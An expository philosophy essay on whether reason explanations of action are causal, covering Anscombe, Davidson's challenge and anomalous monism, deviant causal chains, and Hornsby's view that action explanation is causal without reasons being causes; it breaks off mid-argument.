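# Action explanation and causal explanation: whether explaining what an agent does requires an account of the whole agent

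## What is in dispute when we explain why someone acted?

People explain what someone did by citing what she wanted, what she believed, or what she took to count in favour of doing it. Philosophers call this a *reason explanation*. It is a main subject of the philosophy of action, the field that studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. Plato and Aristotle already wrote about how reasons guide conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) connects the modern interest in the subject with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that reason explanations are often true. They disagree about whether these explanations name the causes of an event, and whether a good enough account of mental states or the brain could replace them.

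In *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby gives the example of someone who gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If somebody asks why she got on, we could answer simply that she thought the bus went to Westminster. We could also say that a mental event, her suddenly recognising the bus as the one she wanted, caused her leg to rise onto the step. Or we could give the neural history, in which cells fired in her motor cortex, signals ran down her spinal cord, her muscles contracted, and her leg rose.

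All three answers may be true, and nobody at the bus stop would feel the need to choose between them, but they do not obviously answer the same question. The neural history ends with a leg going up, and a leg can go up without anyone raising it, as when a doctor taps the knee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) opens with the same point, that if a person's head moves, she may or may not have moved it. The reason answer, by contrast, is about the woman and something she did. It also implies something about what she would otherwise have done, since, as Hornsby remarks, a person who had thought differently would have got on a different bus. The dispute is over whether the reason answer is a rough version of the other two that science will one day complete, or explains something they do not explain at all.

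### Anscombe's "Why?"

There are reasons why all sorts of things happen. When a liquid dissolves salt, the reason why is that salt ionises in that liquid. *Acting for a reason*, a chapter of the 2005 book *Action*, points out that the ionising is not a reason *for the liquid* and does not justify what the liquid did. Someone who asks why a stranger is waving a flag wants a different kind of understanding from the kind the salt explanation gives.

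Anscombe, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein and Aristotle, built her account of intentional action on that difference. She proposed that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this could be circular, since we cannot explain "reason for acting" in terms of intentional action and then explain intentional action in terms of reasons for acting. Saying that the question is about things people do does not help, because "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains something a person did without giving a reason for acting.

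We can isolate the special sense of "Why?" by looking at replies that reject the question. A person might say that she did not know she was doing that, or that the movement was involuntary, although Anscombe warned that the notion of the involuntary takes for granted part of what needs explaining. A person who says "No particular reason", however, has accepted the question and answered that she had no special aim.

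The reply "I did not know I was doing that" has a further use. Suppose that in boarding the bus the woman wakes a man who was asleep by the door. Ask why she got on, and she has an answer. Ask why she woke him, and she says that she had no idea she had. According to Anscombe, a single action can have many descriptions, and the agent may know of it under some and not under others. Philosophers accordingly say that an action is intentional *under a description*: the woman's action is intentional under "boarding the bus" and not under "waking the passenger". Davidson's well-known example has the same shape. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On the view that the *Action* entry attributes to both Davidson and Anscombe, he has performed one action, and only the alerting was unintentional. (Some philosophers count a chain of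 several actions instead.)

Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, thinks that talk of descriptions invites confusion and prefers to distinguish an action from the things a person does. *Get on a bus* is a thing to do, and the woman or anybody else can do it again tomorrow. Her getting on this bus this morning happens only once, and this is what philosophers of action usually call an "action", though ordinary English uses the word more loosely. The difference matters for explanation because a why-question is about a thing done, and a person can do several things in a single action, each of which may need explaining. Hornsby imagines Mary, who moves her finger, flips a switch and turns on a light because she wants to read. "She wanted it to be light enough to read" is a good answer to why she turned on the light. Explaining why she moved her finger requires something more, such as her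 belief that she could flip the switch that way.

### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" also has several meanings. A *normative* reason counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. A *motivating* reason is a consideration for which someone acted. An *explanatory* reason is whatever explains why she acted. A single consideration can be all three. For example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity may count in favour of the tax, motivate a finance minister to introduce it, and explain why she did.

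*Reasons for Action* uses Shakespeare's Othello to show how the three kinds of reason can differ. Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. She had been faithful, so he had no normative reason of the kind he supposed, even if infidelity could ever favour murder. His motivating reason was her alleged infidelity, since that is what he brooded on and what he would have offered in his defence. But the infidelity never took place, and most philosophers hold that something which is not the case cannot explain anything. The killing is explained by the fact that Othello *believed* she had been unfaithful. The same distinction applies to the woman at the bus stop if her bus turns out to go to Waterloo.

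Many true explanations of behaviour mention no motivating reason. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* lists four explanations of why a woman called Jess went to the hospital: to reassure her father, because she always goes on Tuesdays, because she is a dutiful daughter, and because her father was in intensive care. The first cites a goal, the second a habit, the third a character trait, and the fourth the consideration that she thought counted in favour of going. Like the habit and the trait, Othello's jealousy helps explain why he committed murder, but he did not treat it as a reason to do so.

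Until about the end of the twentieth century, most philosophers identified motivating reasons with mental states, a view known as psychologism. *Reasons for Action*, in its 2024 revision, describes it as a minority view. Psychologism gained support partly because it is easy to confuse different things that could count as a person's reason. Suppose Joe runs because he believes he is late. His reason could be his believing that he is late, which is a state he is in, or *that* he believes he is late, which is a fact about him. Most philosophers would now say his reason is simply that he is late. These three candidates are different kinds of thing, and the dispute about causes depends on distinguishing them.

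### Events, states and facts

An *event* is a particular happening, such as a sneeze, a chocolate's melting, or the woman's boarding of the bus. It takes place once, at a time and a place. A *fact* is what one states with a "that" clause, such as the fact that she boarded. Facts do not take place, and they can be about things that did not happen. If a man who wants some peace lets the telephone ring, it is a fact that he did not answer it, but there is no event of his not answering.

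The distinction is easy to miss in English. Hornsby compares "Anna's eating of the apple" with "Anna's eating the apple". The phrase with "of" works like the name of an event: one can make it plural, replace "Anna's" with "the", or add an adjective, as in "the hasty eating of the apple". The phrase without "of" does not readily allow these changes, and is much more like "that Anna ate the apple".

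*States* are harder to classify. Everyone can agree that believing that the bus goes to Westminster, wanting to go there and being tired are all states a person can be in. Many philosophers also speak of "token states", meaning particular items inside a person that, like events, can cause things. Others reply that to say what state a person is in is only to say how things are with *her*, and doesn't imply any extra item.

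With these categories in hand one can separate two forms of words:

1. Q because P.
2. c caused e.

"She got on because she thought the bus went to Westminster" has the form "P because Q", where P and Q stand for whole sentences. A true statement of this form relates one fact to another. "Her recognition of the bus caused the movement of her leg" has the form "c caused e", where c and e stand for names or descriptions of particulars. A true statement of this form says that the first particular produced the second.

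Causal statements and explanations behave differently when one description of an event is substituted for another. If c caused e, and e is the same event as f, then c caused f, however the events are described. So if the man's flipping of the switch was his alerting of the burglar, whatever caused the flipping caused the alerting. Explanations are far more sensitive to wording. "He flipped the switch because he wanted light" gives his reason, but "He alerted the burglar because he wanted light" suggests he thought that alerting the burglar would get him light. Even stress can matter. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, borrows an example from Jonathan Bennett in which asking why *Mary* stole the bicycle is different from asking why Mary stole the *bicycle*, though only one theft took place.

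The "because" form also works when there is no event to substitute for e. For example, "The man let the telephone ring because he did not want anyone to disturb him" explains what the man did, and he did it intentionally.

Not every "because" statement is causal. Seven is prime because no whole number except one and seven divides it, but this explanation doesn't involve one fact making a difference to another. From here on, a *causal explanation* means a true "because" statement in which one fact made a difference to another. "The bridge fell because its bolts were weak" qualifies, even though the weakness of the bolts is not an event. *Event causation* is the relation expressed by "caused" statements, in which one particular event or state produces another. Speakers use the verb "cause" for both. Hornsby accepts "C causes E" as shorthand for a "because" statement about two facts, but objects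 to inferring a claim about two particulars from it.

### What "non-causal" might mean

A philosopher who calls reason explanations "non-causal" may therefore mean either of two things. She may deny that the "because" in them is causal at all. On this view, we explain why the woman got on the bus by showing what she was aiming at, or what made boarding look sensible to her, without making any claim about causes. Or the philosopher may deny only that the explanation reports one thing producing another. She can then still agree that the woman's belief made a difference to what the woman did, and call the explanation causal in that sense.

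The usual labels obscure what is in dispute because "causalism" is defined in different ways. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, defines it as the view that reasons are causes *and* that action explanation is causal explanation, so someone can reject causalism by rejecting either half. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, defines it as the thesis that explanations of human behaviour by reasons are a species of event-causal explanation. By that definition, anyone who accepts causal explanation without event causation is not a causalist. The 2012 text of the *Action* entry reports as dominant the view that reason explanations are "somehow" causal explanations, which leaves open what kind of causal explanation they are. A survey that asked philosophers only whether reason explanations are causal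 would count people on the same side even if they disagreed about nearly everything else in the dispute.

### Four questions

It helps to ask the following separately.

1. Are reason explanations causal explanations?
2. Are reasons causes? This needs a little care. That the bus goes to Westminster is a consideration, and hardly anyone thinks that it reached out and moved the woman's leg. The serious claim is that her *having* the reason, her believing and wanting what she did, is an event or state that produced her action.
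3. Must the explanation mention the agent? Everyone mentions her in passing, since a belief has to be somebody's. The issue is whether an account that spoke only of the states and events in her would still explain what *she* did.
4. Could a lower-level account do the same work? Physicists explain the pressure of a gas over again by describing the motion of its molecules. Perhaps neuroscientists could do likewise for the woman on the bus, and perhaps not.

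The answers combine in more ways than the labels indicate. The table lists five combinations, though the last is more a possible position than a school of thought.

| Position | Causal explanation? | Are reasons causes? | Must it mention the agent? | Could a lower level do the same work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons are causes, and brain science can explain the same thing | Yes | Yes | Only as owner of the states | Yes |
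| Davidson: reasons are causes, but the language of reasons does not reduce to physics | Yes | Yes | Only as owner of the states | No |
| Hornsby | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fully non-causal accounts | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Reasons are causes, but the explanation gets its force elsewhere | No | Yes | Open | Open |

The bottom row may look odd, because if her having a reason caused her action, citing that reason would seem to be a causal explanation. Robert Murray gives a theory of action two tasks. It must identify what connects a reason with an action when someone acts for that reason, and it must identify where explanations of actions get their explanatory force. A philosopher could hold that the connection is event causation and still hold that we understand the action because we see what counted in its favor.

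Some of these views are hard to combine. A neural history is a causal explanation if anything is. So someone who says that reason explanations are not causal will find it hard to add that a neural history could replace them, unless replacing them only means predicting where the woman's legs will go. It is also hard to hold both that the explanation must mention the agent and that an account of her nerves and muscles could replace it. Someone who held both would have to say that a complete description of her parts already counts as mentioning *her*.

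## Why do many philosophers hold that reasons cause actions?

By the 1950s, most philosophers of action held that reasons are not causes. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, points out that this view was historically unusual. Since at least Descartes, most philosophers had thought that a voluntary action was a bodily movement caused by a mental event, a "volition". Opposition to this causal view came from Gilbert Ryle, Wittgenstein and his followers, and philosophers of history and social science who thought that understanding a person is different from explaining a natural process.

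Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), held that when we say a man boasted from vanity, we mean that he boasted on meeting a stranger and that this fits a general truth about him: whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does what he thinks will win them. We are not reporting an inner event that came before the boast and set it off. Wittgenstein's followers had a different worry, about knowledge. We usually learn what causes what by observing that things of one kind regularly follow things of another. But the woman who gets on the bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster doesn't need to have studied her own record with buses to know why she got on. A. I. Melden went furthest, calling causal explanations "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek" of human action.

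### The logical connection argument

The best-known argument for this view starts from David Hume's idea that a cause and its effect are separate things, so only experience can tell us that one produces the other. In Melden's words, a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect". A reason does not seem to meet this requirement. We cannot say what the woman's desire to board the bus is without mentioning boarding the bus. And if she wants to board, knows how, has no stronger desire, and nothing stops her, it seems to follow from the meaning of "wanting" that she will board. Melden concluded that if the desire and the action are connected in meaning in this way, the desire cannot cause the action.

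Davidson answered this argument in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal relations hold between the events themselves, however we describe them. Suppose that A caused B. Then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and we can truly say that the cause of B caused B. Describing A this way makes the statement trivial, so nobody needs an experiment to confirm it, but A still caused B.

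Melden's example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn suggests another version of the argument. When we learn the driver's reason, we redescribe his raising his arm as signalling. There is then only one event, and an event cannot cause itself. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he pointed out that we often redescribe events by mentioning their causes. For example, when we learn that a man's injury is a burn, we redescribe the injury by its cause, but the burn is still a different event from the fire that caused it.

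Davidson also thought that the connection between wanting and doing was looser than his opponents supposed. "She wanted to turn on the light" does not entail that she turned it on. Even if wanting were simply a disposition to act, as solubility is a disposition to dissolve, this would not rule out a causal connection. If a lump of sugar is soluble and in water, it follows logically that it dissolves, but putting it in water still causes it to dissolve. And wanting is more than a disposition to act, since a desire also shows itself in feelings and in other things the person does.

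These replies seem correct, and they did a lot to end the consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the non-causalists of the period had relied mostly on negative arguments, and it was hard to find a clear account of what kind of explanation they thought a reason gave instead. But the replies show only that reasons *could* be causes, so Davidson needed a further argument that they are.

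### Having a reason and acting because of it

Davidson began by saying what a reason for an action consists of. He called it a *primary reason*, and it has two parts. One is a *pro-attitude*, his catch-all term for wanting something, valuing it, thinking it a duty, or being in any other way in favour of it. (The agent need not think the thing worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint.) The other part is a belief that connects the attitude with the action. More exactly, a primary reason for an action under a certain description consists of

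- a pro-attitude towards actions that have some property, and
- a belief that this action, under that description, has the property.

In the case of the woman at the bus stop, the description is "getting on this bus" and the property is taking her to Westminster. She was in favour of doing something that would take her to Westminster, and she believed that getting on this bus would do so. Together, the attitude and the belief show what counted in favour of getting on, from her point of view. They do not show this for "waking the passenger by the door", because she did not believe that waking him would take her to Westminster.

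Suppose a man to whom she owes money is walking towards the stop. She wants to avoid him and believes that getting on the bus will let her, so she now has two primary reasons for boarding. She had been planning to wait for the next bus, which is usually emptier, and gets on this one only to avoid him. She still wants to get to Westminster and believes this bus goes there, but it is false that she gets on *because* she wants to get to Westminster.

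The woman had two reasons to board, avoiding her creditor and getting to Westminster, but she acted only on the first. Both reasons make boarding look sensible, so that cannot be what distinguishes the one she acted on. Davidson's answer was that the primary reason for which someone acts is the *cause* of her action. Wanting to avoid the creditor caused the woman to board, and wanting to get to Westminster did not. Philosophers now call the demand to explain the difference between having a reason and acting because of it *Davidson's challenge*.

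Melden hoped to explain the driver's action by its setting. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. Davidson objected that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. The same facts could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend.

Davidson's challenge shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who says that reasons explain actions without causing them, but it did not prove that reasons are causes. He presented his view as the best account available "failing a satisfactory alternative", and non-causalists have since proposed alternatives, some of which appeal to what the agent was aiming at.

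Davidson also answered the objection that desires and beliefs are states, and a state cannot make something happen at a particular moment. He replied that we do cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually an event associated with the state anyway. The driver, for example, signalled when he noticed his turn coming up. Davidson answered the worry about self-knowledge by saying that we can know what moved us without induction and still sometimes get it wrong. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which desire led to the poisoning.

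Alvarez notes that some philosophers who find Davidson's challenge convincing accept that reason explanations are causal without accepting that reasons are causes. Hornsby is one of them. She imagines Mary and Jane, who both think a question stupid, favour leaving stupid questions unanswered, and deliberately fail to answer. Mary keeps quiet because the question is stupid, while Jane does so because Jack is in the room, and she never joins in when he is there. The difference between having a reason and acting on it is as clear here as at the bus stop, and Hornsby agrees that it is causal. But, as with the unanswered telephone, there is no event for Mary's reason to have caused. So the challenge seems to support a causal "because", and concluding that one item produces another takes a further step.

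### The standard story

Most causalists took the further step, and the result is what philosophers call the *standard story* of action. Hornsby quotes a version by Michael Smith, one of its main defenders. In this version, actions are bodily movements, and a movement is an action because the agent's desire for some end, and her belief that moving her body in the relevant way will achieve it, both cause the movement and rationalize it. A desire and belief rationalize a movement, in Davidson's sense of the word, when they constitute the agent's reason for it.

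On this story, the movement of the woman's leg onto the step is an action because her desire to avoid her creditor and her belief that stepping up would help caused it. If her leg rises because a doctor taps her knee, the movement does not count as an action, since no desire or belief of hers caused it.

Many causalists now include a third mental state, an intention, which the desire and belief produce and which in turn produces the movement. In 1963 Davidson thought that the phrase "the intention with which she acted" did not refer to anything and only redescribed the action in terms of its reason. By 1978 he had changed his mind, partly because people can intend to do something, such as build a squirrel house, and never act on it. An intention that is never acted on must be a state of some kind, and Davidson saw no reason to suppose that this kind of state is absent when people do act.

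Smith thinks the standard story is correct but incomplete as an account of agency. He has asked what we must add to it to describe people who act as they morally should, and he has continued to defend it in *Four objections to the standard story of action (and four replies)* (Smith 2012).

The causal account is appealing partly because it explains action using only desires, beliefs, movements and causation, without a special act of will or a soul that intervenes in nature. But desires and beliefs do not seem much like the things physicists study, so a causalist still has to explain how they could move a leg.

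### Anomalous monism

Davidson gave his explanation in "Mental Events" (1970). He starts with three claims that he thinks are true, although they seem to conflict.

1. **Causal interaction.** At least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
2. **Causation requires strict laws.** If one event causes another, the two have some descriptions under which a strict law connects them.
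3. **There are no strict psychological laws.** No strict law applies to events described in mental terms, whether it would connect them with physical events or with each other.

A *strict* law is one without exceptions or escape clauses such as "other things being equal". Davidson gives perception as one example of causal interaction. When a man sees that a ship is approaching, the approaching ship has caused him to believe that it is approaching. In action, mental events cause physical ones. If somebody sank the *Bismarck*, his decisions and perceptions caused his body to move, and those movements caused the ship to sink.

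If mental events have physical effects, and causes need strict laws, then it seems there must be strict laws about mental events. Davidson avoids this conclusion by holding that a cause and its effect need to fall under a strict law only under some descriptions. Suppose that the hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13. Davidson thinks it only slightly less silly to look for a strict law about hurricanes and catastrophes. If a strict law covers the case, it will be stated in the vocabulary of physics. In the same way, a mental event can fall under a strict law even if no strict law mentions anything mental.

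Davidson concludes from the three claims that mental events are physical events. The woman's noticing her bus caused her leg to move, so some strict law connects the two events under some descriptions. That law cannot describe the noticing in mental terms, because no strict law describes events that way. Davidson thinks only physics can be expected to provide a closed system of strict laws, since too many things outside the mind affect it for psychology to form a closed system of its own. The law must therefore be a physical law, and the noticing must have a physical description. For Davidson, any event with a physical description is a physical event, so her noticing the bus is a physical event, presumably in her brain, even if nobody ever finds out which one.

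He called this view *anomalous monism*. It is monism because every mental event that interacts with the physical world is physical. It is anomalous because no strict laws apply to these events when we describe them in mental terms. The identity is between particular events, so it does not imply that noticing a bus is always the same kind of neural firing. Davidson accepted that the mental depends on the physical, in the sense that two events could not be exactly alike physically and differ mentally. Still, on his view, someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to explain any mental event described in mental terms.

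Davidson argues that there are no strict psychological laws. The difficulty shows up even in defining a single belief by behaviour. If we define believing that there is life on Mars as a tendency to say "Yes" when asked, the definition works only if the person understands English, takes the sounds as a question, and means to answer it. Adding these conditions brings back mental notions. Davidson thinks such definitions always fail in this way, because we cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time. We make sense of each belief in the light of her other beliefs, desires and intentions, and we revise earlier attributions to keep the whole picture reasonably rational. Nothing in physics corresponds to this demand for rationality. So rough generalisations about what people do when they want something may be true and useful, but we could not refine them into strict laws while still using words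 like "want".

Davidson admitted that nothing he could say for this claim deserved to be called a proof, and he assumed the other two. The requirement of strict laws is the easiest to doubt. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any strict law about it, as Davidson says, and it is not obvious why such a law must exist. The derivation also assumes that causal interaction is a relation between particular events, which Hornsby disputes. Still, anomalous monism is attractive for anyone who accepts the premises, because reasons can move bodies in a physical world and physics does not have to replace explanation by reasons.

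### The climber

The most persistent difficulty for the standard story is one Davidson raised against his own view. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief would rationalize letting go, and they cause his hold to loosen by unnerving him, but he does not let go intentionally.

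Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil (2007) distinguishes cases like the climber's, where the deviation occurs between the mental states and the movement, from cases where it occurs after the movement. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman acted, since he intentionally fired the gun, but he did not intentionally kill his victim in that way. The climber, however, seems not to have acted at all.

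Davidson responded that the desire and belief must cause the action *in the right way*. Other causalists have tried to specify what the right way is.

One proposal is that events must follow the agent's plan. The gunman's plan didn't include the pigs, so it seems to give the right answer about him. But as Keil objects, events always depart a little from our plans, and plans leave out most of the details, so we still need to know which departures matter. The proposal also helps little with the climber, who may have no plan beyond loosening his hold. Requiring an intention doesn't help either, because he could decide to let go and be so horrified at his decision that his hands slip before he carries it out.

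Another approach is to leave the problem to science. Alvin Goldman thought that a full account of how wants and beliefs lead to action would require a great deal of neurophysiology, and that it was unfair to expect this of a philosopher. Perhaps neurophysiologists will discover a normal process that produces actions, and will find that it went wrong in the climber. Keil replies that the climber need not be physiologically odd. Frightened people's hands do slip, and this breaks no law of nature. He compares the case to a medicine's side effects, which a chemist cannot tell from its main effects by their physical properties, because the difference depends on which effects people wanted. Similarly, a scientist looking for the "right" process would first have to know which movements were intentional actions, which is what the analysis was supposed to determine.

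A more promising repair is to require *sensitivity*. When someone acts intentionally, what she does depends on the details of what she intends. If the woman had intended to step a little higher, her leg would have gone a little higher. The climber's nerves, by contrast, would probably have produced the same slip even if he had intended to open only his left hand or to let the rope out slowly. This condition does not mention intentional action, so it isn't obviously circular.

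But Christopher Peacocke described a case that seems to satisfy this condition. Imagine a patient whose brain no longer controls her limbs. A neurophysiologist reads her intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body makes exactly the movements she intends. The movements are fully sensitive to her intentions, but Peacocke denied that they are her intentional actions, because she does not originate them. One might disagree and treat the neurophysiologist as an unusual kind of prosthesis. A causalist who agrees with Peacocke will want to add that the causal chain must not run through another agent's choices, but would then be using the idea of one person's agency to explain another's.

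Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends a related proposal, that mental states must cause movements *in virtue of their contents*. Torbjörn Tännsjö has questioned it, and the climber's case shows one way it needs care. The content of the climber's thought matters to what happens, because the thought of dropping a man is what unnerves him. To exclude his case, we have to say that the content must operate as a reason for letting go and not just as something frightening, which is close to the distinction we were trying to explain.

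Harry Frankfurt ties action to *guidance*, the control an agent has over a movement while it is happening. A spider crossing a table controls its legs as it goes, and Frankfurt thinks that this is already a simple kind of action. The climber does not control the opening of his hands. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories from deviant chains and should build an account of action on control. A causalist can instead require that an intention guide the movement throughout. But a woman might use her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Her intention guides the left arm the whole way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the left arm's movement is only an effect of what she does with her right. The guidance therefore has to be direct, and philosophers have not agreed on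 how to define "direct". If the account requires that *she* guide the movement, and not merely that one of her mental states does, it no longer explains action in terms of mental states and their effects.

Davidson himself gave up looking for a definition. The right kind of causal chain would have to run through reasoning that meets standards of rationality, and he doubted that anyone could describe it without using notions such as a good reason. Keil thinks he was right to give up. Davidson still kept the causal view. He thought he had shown that acting with an intention involves no mysterious act of will, only attitudes, actions and causal relations among them, even if we cannot define it in those terms.

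That position is consistent. The climber shows that causation by a rationalizing desire and belief is not *enough* for intentional action, but it could still be necessary. The climber also weakens the argument that made causalism popular, however. Davidson had asked what separates acting because of a reason from merely having it, and answered that the reason causes the action. The climber had a reason to let go, and having it caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason. A causalist who replies that the reason must cause the action in the right way therefore has to give much the same explanation that Davidson demanded from Melden.

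## What does Hornsby think an action explanation tells us?

Hornsby thinks that Davidson's challenge is a good one and that he drew too much from it. Near the start of his 1963 paper he claims that giving someone's reason is a way of giving a causal explanation. By the end he is claiming that reasons are causes. Many readers have treated these as the same claim, but in *Anomalousness in Action* Hornsby separates them:

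- (CE) Rationalization is a species of causal explanation.
- (C) Reasons are causes.

(Davidson uses "rationalization" to mean explaining what someone did by giving her reason, not making an excuse for it.) Hornsby accepts (CE) and rejects (C), so her account is non-causal only with respect to event causation. In her view, the woman got on the bus *because* she thought it went to Westminster, and this "because" is causal, but she denies that the woman's thinking so was an item that produced her boarding.

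### Why the "because" is causal

Hornsby takes her argument for (CE) from Davidson. The woman at the bus stop has two reasons for boarding but acts only on her wish to avoid her creditor. According to Hornsby, having that reason made the difference to her boarding and moved her to board. These are causal notions. If we need them to say how acting on a reason differs from merely having it, then reason explanations are causal explanations. The argument does not depend on any theory of what causation is, and it contains no mention of laws.

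Philosophers who deny that reason explanations are causal reply that once we know a woman wants something on the other side of the road, we can see that she has a reason to cross without learning anything about what causes what. Hornsby agrees, but says that this doesn't yet explain why the woman crossed. For that, we need to know that she crossed *because* she had that reason. We can't discover this by thinking about what it would be sensible for her to do. We have to find out whether her crossing actually depended on what she wanted.

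Making a difference may not always be causal. Having no divisors except one and itself, for example, makes the difference between a number's being prime and its not being prime. But we can know which numbers are prime without finding out what actually happened, whereas we do have to find out which of her reasons moved the woman. Reason explanations therefore seem to belong with explanations of why bridges fall rather than with explanations in arithmetic.

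### Doing something when there is no event

In Hornsby's examples, a man intentionally lets the telephone ring, Mary intentionally leaves a stupid question unanswered, and Bill protests by deliberately failing to show up at a meeting. *Agency and Actions* adds a woman who decides that she shouldn't take a chocolate and doesn't reach for the box, and someone who pays no attention to a person who irritates her. We can explain all of these by saying what the people thought and wanted, but in none of them is there a particular event that is the person's doing what they did. The man breathes while the telephone rings, and perhaps he turns a page, but neither of these events is his letting it ring.

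If (C) is true, some statements of the form "r caused a" should be true, where "r" stands for someone's having a reason and "a" for her action. In Mary's case there is nothing for "a" to stand for. But there is a causal difference between Mary and Jane, who keeps quiet only because Jack is there, and that difference cannot be that one woman's reason caused her action.

Hornsby claims only that there is *sometimes* no event when we use the word "not" to describe what someone did, and one clear case would be enough to establish this. In other cases there is an event. If the chocolates were so tempting that the woman had to tense her muscles to hold herself back, her tensing them would be an event, and perhaps it would be her refraining. A single event can also be someone's doing one thing and her not doing another.

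These cases are a problem for the standard story, which identifies actions with bodily movements. Its defenders want to say what agency is in general, and they treat doing something intentionally as the mark of agency, because what people do intentionally is what their beliefs and desires explain. The man with the telephone does something intentionally without moving, so the standard story leaves out a case that its own defenders should count as agency.

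Michael Smith has replied that the standard story covers such cases if any orientation of the body, including keeping still, can count as a bodily movement. The woman can keep her arm from moving towards the chocolates only by keeping it somewhere else. Keeping it there is her act of refraining, and her desires and beliefs cause it in the usual way. Clarke sets out this proposal in *Negative Agency* and argues against it.

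Clarke asks us to suppose that the woman's arms were already hanging at her sides and stay there. Gravity may be all that keeps them in place, just as it keeps the chocolates in the box. She could move her arms or the chocolates, so in one sense the position of both is under her control. But her desires and beliefs are not *causing* the chocolates to stay in the box, and they need not be causing her arms to stay at her sides either. Similarly, we can speed up or slow down our breathing at will, but most of the time we are not controlling its rate.

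Smith's proposal does fit some cases. A mime who holds a pose has to make constant small adjustments to her muscles, and it is plausible that her not moving just is her holding the pose. A woman who doubts her willpower might shove her hands into her pockets to stop herself from taking a chocolate. Most refraining takes less effort. Clarke says he has refrained from smoking for twenty years. It is hard to believe that his refraining is a single thing spread over two decades, including the nights when he was asleep.

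So Hornsby seems to be right that people can do things intentionally without there being any event of their doing them. A causalist might accept this and give such cases an account of their own. Buckareff (2018), in *I'm just sitting around doing nothing*, argues that causalists should distinguish their general theory of intentional agency from their theory of intentional action. Clarke thinks that Hornsby and Smith both start from a mistaken assumption, that a causal theory has to cover all of agency in the same way. He suggests that a person refrains from doing something at a certain time if

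- she has the ability and opportunity to do it then, and believes that she can;
- she intends, shortly before and at that time, not to do it;
- her intention prevents her from doing it, without undermining her control over whether she does it; and
- she is aware that she is not doing it.

Here the intention does causal work. If the woman had not intended to leave the chocolates alone, she would have gone on to take one. But Clarke does not need to find an event, or anything else, that is her refraining. (He offers these conditions as sufficient, and allows that people also refrain in other ways.)

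Hornsby had already considered the suggestion that there are two sorts of explanation, one for cases with an event and one for cases without. Suppose someone spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She might have put a sleeping tablet in the principal performer's drink, or she might have failed to turn up. Only in the first case is there a bodily movement that is her spoiling the show. But in either case we say that she spoiled the show because she wanted revenge, and it need not matter which she did. Hornsby finds it implausible that we are looking for a different sort of causal statement in each case.

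This is a good argument that we use a single form of explanation. It is less clear that the same sort of fact must make the explanation true each time. Suppose we learn that a plant died because of how its owner treated it. She may have poured bleach on it, or she may have never watered it. We can accept the explanation before we find out which. But if she poured bleach on it, an event caused the plant's death, and if she never watered it, perhaps no event did. Nobody would conclude from the second possibility that bleach doesn't kill plants. A causalist can say something similar about the show. If the woman drugged the drink, her wanting revenge caused her to move in a certain way, and if she stayed at home, her wanting revenge explains what she did without causing any movement.

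The cases without an event therefore refute the claim that *every* reason explanation reports event causation. They also show that we can accept a reason explanation as causal without committing ourselves to the claim that one item produced another. They leave open whether reasons cause actions when an action does occur, which is the subject of Hornsby's remaining arguments.

### What we want to know when we ask why

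Suppose that X offers Y some aspirins, and somebody asks why. According to Hornsby, the question is why X did what she did, not why there was an event of X's offering aspirins to Y. "An action-explanation tells one about the agent", she writes. When we hear that X wanted to help relieve Y's headache, we learn something about X that makes her offer understandable.

Hornsby contrasts two ways of explaining why someone acted. Ordinarily we say "X did it because she wanted to help", and hardly anybody needs persuading that such statements are often true. On the standard story, we would have to say something like "X's desire to help caused an event which was her bodily movement". Hornsby thinks philosophers move from the first statement to the second only because they are already thinking about events.

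An obvious objection is that "X offered aspirins to Y" already implies there was an event. Davidson argued that a sentence like "Mary stole the bicycle" contains a hidden claim that there was an event of Mary stealing it. If so, explaining why Mary stole the bicycle would seem to mean explaining why that event occurred.

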